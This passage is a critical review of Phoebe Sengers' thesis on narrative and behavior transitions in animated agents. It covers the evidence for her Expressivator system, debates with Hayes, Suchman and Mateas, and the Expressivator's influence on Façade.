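Sengers' most direct evidence about viewers comes from two versions of the Patient's death. In the version without a transition, the lamp trembles while the Overseer lowers a machine over it. One user thought the machine was taking an x-ray. In the version with a transition, the lamp's light comes back on. It looks slowly up at the machine, turns trembling toward the camera, and then does both again. Sengers reports that people who saw this version understood better what was happening and felt far more pity.

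Sengers does not say how many people saw each version or what she asked them. The pity may also have come from the lamp looking straight at the user, which most transitions do not involve. She acknowledges that she had only anecdotal evidence that transitions made the lamp seem more alive, and that she had hardly tested the system rigorously.

James Lester, who worked on animated teaching characters, helped Sengers design a user study, but she writes in her acknowledgements that it "unfortunately never came into being". In Chapter 7, she proposes a test in which people would use the system with or without transitions and say aloud what they thought the lamp was doing and why. Researchers would compare these comments with what the designer had meant.

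Without such a study, Sengers could not establish that viewers recognized the lamp's behaviors, understood the connections between them, or found the lamp more intentional because of the transitions. The quality of the animation made these questions harder to answer. Sengers made a good-looking version of the head-banging in an animation editor in about five minutes, but she needed days to program it through Hap, where she had little control over exact timing. Sometimes the lamp seemed to be nodding or having a seizure. If viewers misunderstood a scene like this, the cause could be the movement rather than the idea behind the transition.

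Sengers had better evidence that the Expressivator helped the programmer. She spent many days trying to get the Overseer's simple behaviors to happen at the right times in Hap, and succeeded only after borrowing the Expressivator's control for deleting old behaviors. This is one programmer's experience with a system she had built herself, but it shows that the controls solved a practical problem. However, deleting a behavior could delay the agent's reaction by perhaps a tenth of a second.

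Sengers doubted that average scores were the right way to judge an agent meant as communication. A designer might prefer an agent that deeply affected a few people to one that slightly affected many, just as sales figures don't determine whether a novel is good. That standard is reasonable for art but less suitable for an office robot or an automated flight system, which everyone who works with it needs to understand.

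Under her proposed test, the designer's meaning also counts as the correct one, whereas according to narrative psychology, viewers construct stories for themselves. Sengers recognized this tension in her own work. She contrasted the Patient with Penny's robot *Petit Mal*, which did little more than move around and avoid obstacles. Penny designed it so that people could interpret it in many ways, and she thought this openness gave the robot a liveliness that her lamp lacked.

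## How the thesis was received

Sengers expected many readers to object long before they reached her account of the lamp. In the first chapter, she describes humanists who saw AI as bad science in the service of the military and big business, and AI researchers who found such worries silly. A cultural theorist once asked her, when they were introduced, how it felt to be "the instrument of global capital" in replacing workers with machinery. Sengers asked in return how it felt to be the university's instrument for training happy materialist consumers. She tells the story to show how quickly these conversations shut down, and adds that scientists are just as capable of starting such exchanges.

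### Babies and bathwater

Sengers' main example of hostility from within AI is *On Babies and Bathwater*, published in *AI Magazine* (Hayes, Ford and Agnew, 1994). *On Babies and Bathwater* tells a fable about two healthy babies, Representation and Science, and two dangerous nannies. "SitNanny" stands for situated action, the approach that Suchman had proposed. "RadNanny" stands for radical social constructivism, the view that society rather than nature determines what scientists believe.

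Hayes and colleagues use the fable to make a serious argument. They grant that individual scientists often fall short of disinterested inquiry, but hold that the combined result is still knowledge that has had a good chance of being corrected against reality. A sociologist who says the natural world has little influence on scientists' beliefs must have learned this by observing scientists, who are part of the natural world. Denying that observation gives science authority would therefore undermine the sociologist's own claim.

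Hayes and colleagues think this view endangers AI because researchers who locate knowledge in a community, rather than in anyone's head, may conclude that internal representations explain nothing. AI would then lose an idea that, for them, explained how a physical thing could think and led to predictions that experiments had largely confirmed. In their example, a plumber and a customer are in a kitchen, and when the plumber leaves, the knowledge of plumbing leaves too. They grant that the meaning of the plumber's ideas may well depend on a community of plumbers, but argue that the ideas are still in the plumber's head.

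Hayes and colleagues also think their opponents misunderstand the word "representation", often taking it to mean something like a text or picture that a person consciously consults. AI researchers use the word more broadly, for structures that may be unconscious and may be shaped by social context. Hayes and colleagues accuse Suchman of a version of this mistake because she contrasts plans that work like programs with plans that work like maps, as if these were rival accounts of the same thing.

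These critics accept many of the lessons of situated action. They agree, for example, that a driver going from downtown San Francisco to the airport can get into the left lane of Highway 101 south and stay there without planning a route. But they object that researchers went from this sensible observation to rejecting representation altogether.

Sengers replies mostly to the attack on science studies. She says the field is generally agnostic about whether science is arbitrary, and that it claims no better access to reality than scientists have. She accuses Hayes and colleagues of quoting critics out of context and adopting a tone that ruled out discussion. She also points out that the heroes of the fable are male babies living a life of leisure, while the villains are working women.

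This deals with the caricature better than with the argument. In one of the disputed quotations, the sociologist Harry Collins wrote that the natural world has "a small or nonexistent role" in the construction of scientific knowledge. That does not sound agnostic, and Sengers gives no context that would change its meaning. She also does not answer the defense of representation, though her project does not require her to reject it. The Expressivator itself stores labels for what viewers have probably seen.

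Sengers makes a stronger reply by citing people who had combined science with cultural criticism. Paul Gross and Norman Levitt, two prominent opponents of science studies, had argued that its practitioners were ignorant of the science they criticized. Sengers notes that their survey omitted Richard Lewontin, a distinguished geneticist who also wrote about the cultural side of biology. She also cites Martha Crouch, a botanist who concluded that the way her field was funded and botanists' naive faith in their work undermined goals such as feeding the hungry. Crouch set out to help her colleagues achieve those goals by bringing cultural studies into botany.

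Sengers found similar work in and around AI. Chapman had argued that some of the field's most influential papers contained no theorems or experiments but gave researchers powerful ways of thinking. The cognitive scientist Francisco Varela, with Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, connected the study of the mind with Buddhist meditation. They argued that people can examine their own experience in a disciplined way, so knowledge can be subjective without being arbitrary.

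Their argument bears most directly on the worry behind the fable, that anything goes once science loses its special standing. Sengers held herself to building what she proposed. Building the Expressivator tested her ideas about how to coordinate behaviors, but without a user study it could not test her ideas about viewers.

Sengers adopts an insult from the article. Hayes and colleagues had complained that situated researchers were adding sociology, political theory "and God knows what else" to AI. She lists the ingredients of her own method, including animation, medicine and the theory of narrative, and ends with the same phrase.

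### Suchman's reply to the later essay

In 2004, the journal *electronic book review* published an exchange about *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, Sengers' much shorter account of the work. In *Lucy Suchman responds (excerpt)*, Suchman (2004) found the essay as hard to put together as the agents it described. She wrote that she was following the discussion of schizophrenia with growing interest when the essay threw her, like Alice through the looking-glass, into a world of system-building with its own problems and characters.

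Suchman's deeper objection was to the use of narrative. In her words, "Life is only metaphorically a story." She argued that an author can design a story to help people understand it, but people in ordinary life work out what they mean together, with no author to stipulate their intentions or check that these have come across. The stories they tell about themselves are provisional and fragile.

This objection also applies to the design of the Expressivator. Its record of signs depends on a designer being able to say when a viewer has understood a movement, but Suchman denies that anyone can definitively track what people have communicated. The essay had described meaning as a negotiation between the interpreter and the events, and said designers should respect this. Yet a viewer of the *Industrial Graveyard* cannot negotiate with the program.

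Sengers conceded most of this. She replied that life is not a story, and that the Patient is therefore not alive. She defended the lamp as an obvious cartoon, built by someone with a purpose, which avoids the all-knowing tone of a nature documentary. In her view, whoever tells a story about life must be identifiable and answerable for it. She added that the Patient's story was her own, referring to an earlier essay she had written about institutionalization. She also admitted that the program gave the audience "prepackaged narrative" and little room for interpretation.

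Sengers contrasted the Patient with Penny's robot *Petit Mal*, which people could interpret in many ways and which seemed livelier to her as a result. She also saw a drawback in this openness, because it was unclear how to give the robot more complex behavior without limiting how people could interpret it. She placed *Petit Mal* and the Patient near opposite ends of a spectrum and suggested that someone try building something in between.

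Sengers conceded less to the looking-glass complaint. She thought Suchman's advice might lead to a project driven by cultural criticism, which would tell agent builders to break completely with their tradition. Such criticism could be useful, but builders would be unlikely to listen to people who refused to work on their problems. Readers had to put in extra effort because no single perspective covered both fields. She expected the fields to combine only case by case, around particular problems. This is more modest than the thesis's premise that AI and humanistic studies of it could benefit greatly from each other.

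### Mateas and Expressive AI

Mateas, who had a similar project, responded sympathetically. In 1999 he and Sengers had organized a symposium on narrative and AI, which Wardrip-Fruin recalled in a post excerpted on Grand Text Auto's *Blog-Based Peer Review* (2008). Mateas's approach, which he called Expressive AI, combines AI research with making art. One example is *Office Plant #1*, a sculpture that responds physically to the content of email arriving at the computer beside it. Another is *Terminal Time*, which constructs ideologically biased documentary histories in response to audience feedback.

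Both approaches treat an AI system as a representation through which an author communicates with an audience. Mateas also counted both as critical technical practice, in which technical work includes questioning the assumptions behind it. He thought the main difference was Sengers' focus on agents. *Terminal Time* is plainly a cultural work made with AI, but calling it an agent would make the word meaningless. An artist who thinks only in terms of agents could miss other possibilities. Mateas asked what would change if Sengers replaced "agent" with "AI system" in her postulates.

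Sengers answered that nothing would, and that "Socially Situated Agent Design" might have been a better name. The postulates would even hold for any computational system, but they would then be the postulates of human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. She had chosen agents as an extreme case because researchers theorized them as existing independently of their makers and audience. Her answer makes the postulates more general but less original. If another field had long accepted them, her contribution was to persuade agent builders that they applied to agents too.

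Mateas and Sengers also disagreed about how many disciplines a critical technical practice needs. Mateas thought criticism mostly takes things apart, so a practice also needs at least two fields that produce something. His own were art and AI, with cultural theory carrying ideas between them. He saw the same structure in Sengers' work, with narrative psychology as the third leg. Sengers replied that this would be a wobbly stool, because narrative psychology was by far the shortest leg. She thought two practices could be enough if one was technical and the other brought a critical perspective to it.

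Comparing the approaches led Sengers to revise one of Agre's rules. Agre had said that the work begins with a technical problem, moves to philosophy and ends with a technical solution. Sengers' work on the Expressivator followed this order, but Mateas began with what he wanted to communicate and let that determine the technical problems. Sengers decided that the order did not matter, as long as the practice made sense from both the technical and the critical side.

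### The missing director

Wardrip-Fruin discussed the thesis itself in the draft of his book *Expressive Processing* he posted online in 2008. He revised the draft before publication, as he explained in Grand Text Auto's *Blog-Based Peer Review* (2009). He admired the Expressivator as a middle path between scripted animation, which audiences find easy to follow, and characters that act for themselves. But he thought it left out the reason the Oz Project had wanted such flexible characters.

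The Oz group had explored that reason in an experiment with live actors. A participant entered a makeshift bus station to buy a ticket and met an unhelpful clerk, a nearly blind passenger and a young man whose begging turned into robbery at knifepoint. An offstage director guided the actors through wireless headphones. Participants found the experience gripping. The group took this as support for its plan for interactive drama, in which software characters would act fairly independently while a program called a drama manager steered the story.

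The Expressivator has no drama manager. Sengers had not set out to build one, so this is a criticism of the work's scope. But the thesis leaves open whether transitions would still make sense if a drama manager kept changing what the character was supposed to do.

### What *Façade* took from the Expressivator

Mateas and the game developer Andrew Stern worked on combining characters with a drama manager in *Façade*, an interactive drama in which the player talks with Grace and Trip, a couple in a strained relationship. They programmed the characters in ABL, a behavior-based language descended from Hap. In *Façade, Petz, and The Expressivator*, Wardrip-Fruin (2007) asked the two about their sources, and they gave rather different answers.

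Mateas said that the Expressivator had directly influenced ABL. Sengers had added her meta-level controls, which let one behavior detect and change others, on top of an existing language, while ABL made such controls part of the language. *Façade* divides the drama into short units called beats. Each beat has a standard sequence of goals, along with "handlers", which are behaviors that act on other behaviors and, among other things, arrange transitions.

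*Façade* also uses transitions to lead into and out of beats. For example, after a tense exchange, the character who is out of favor may remark sarcastically that they are all friends here. Mateas was sure that reading the thesis had influenced his and Stern's thinking about transitions. Stern remembered Sengers' discussion of them, but had already used similar behaviors in *Petz* and *Babyz*, his earlier games about virtual animals and babies. A pet that had finished eating might look to the player for reassurance before starting to play. Stern had arrived at this by testing his own designs, because it "obviously seems natural".

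Stern's account supports the engineering idea, since a designer with no interest in anti-psychiatry reached much the same solution. It also weakens any claim that designers needed cultural theory to reach it. Mateas, who liked Sengers' critical analysis of AI, made a similar point in the correspondence, noting that showing a character's inner life is "bread-and-butter to designers and artists".

The two also differed over whether *Façade* had solved the problem of incoherence. Stern was unsure, because players could still make the characters jump from topic to topic. He thought it helped that the available responses all served the same dramatic purpose, so that an unexpected mention of sex would still reveal the tension between Grace and Trip. Mateas replied that such jumps were not "schizophrenia" in Sengers' sense, because players know that they changed the topic themselves. It would be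 schizophrenia, he said, if the characters then went back to the old topic without warning, for reasons hidden in the program.

A commenter on Wardrip-Fruin's draft, who signed as Mark, thought *Façade* owed more to Sengers' broader idea that agents exist to communicate something from an author. *Façade*'s beats direct most of the action, and the characters' autonomy fills in small details. Wardrip-Fruin agreed that this idea was separate from Sengers' criticism of modular behaviors, though Mark doubted she would separate them. The correspondence shows a debt to Sengers for the controls and, less firmly, for transitions. Mark's suggestion about the broader idea is an interpretation of the finished work.

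### Beyond agents

By 2004, Sengers was applying the approach to other kinds of technology. She had worked with Penny and others on avatars, which represent human users, and had reconsidered how independent an avatar should be from its user. In a project that was not about agents, she was also working on smart appliances meant to make people more aware of the environment in daily life.

Sengers drew three general principles from this work. People should evaluate a system in relation to the society that shapes it and that it affects, as well as by technical measures. Systems contain culturally specific assumptions, which affect how the systems behave and what users experience. Responsible designers should therefore choose those assumptions carefully.

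Behaviors, transitions and narrative do not appear in these principles. The Expressivator was a way to get a designer's meaning across to an audience. Under the third principle, however, designers should examine that meaning before they build it into a machine, so a system could communicate perfectly and still violate the principle.
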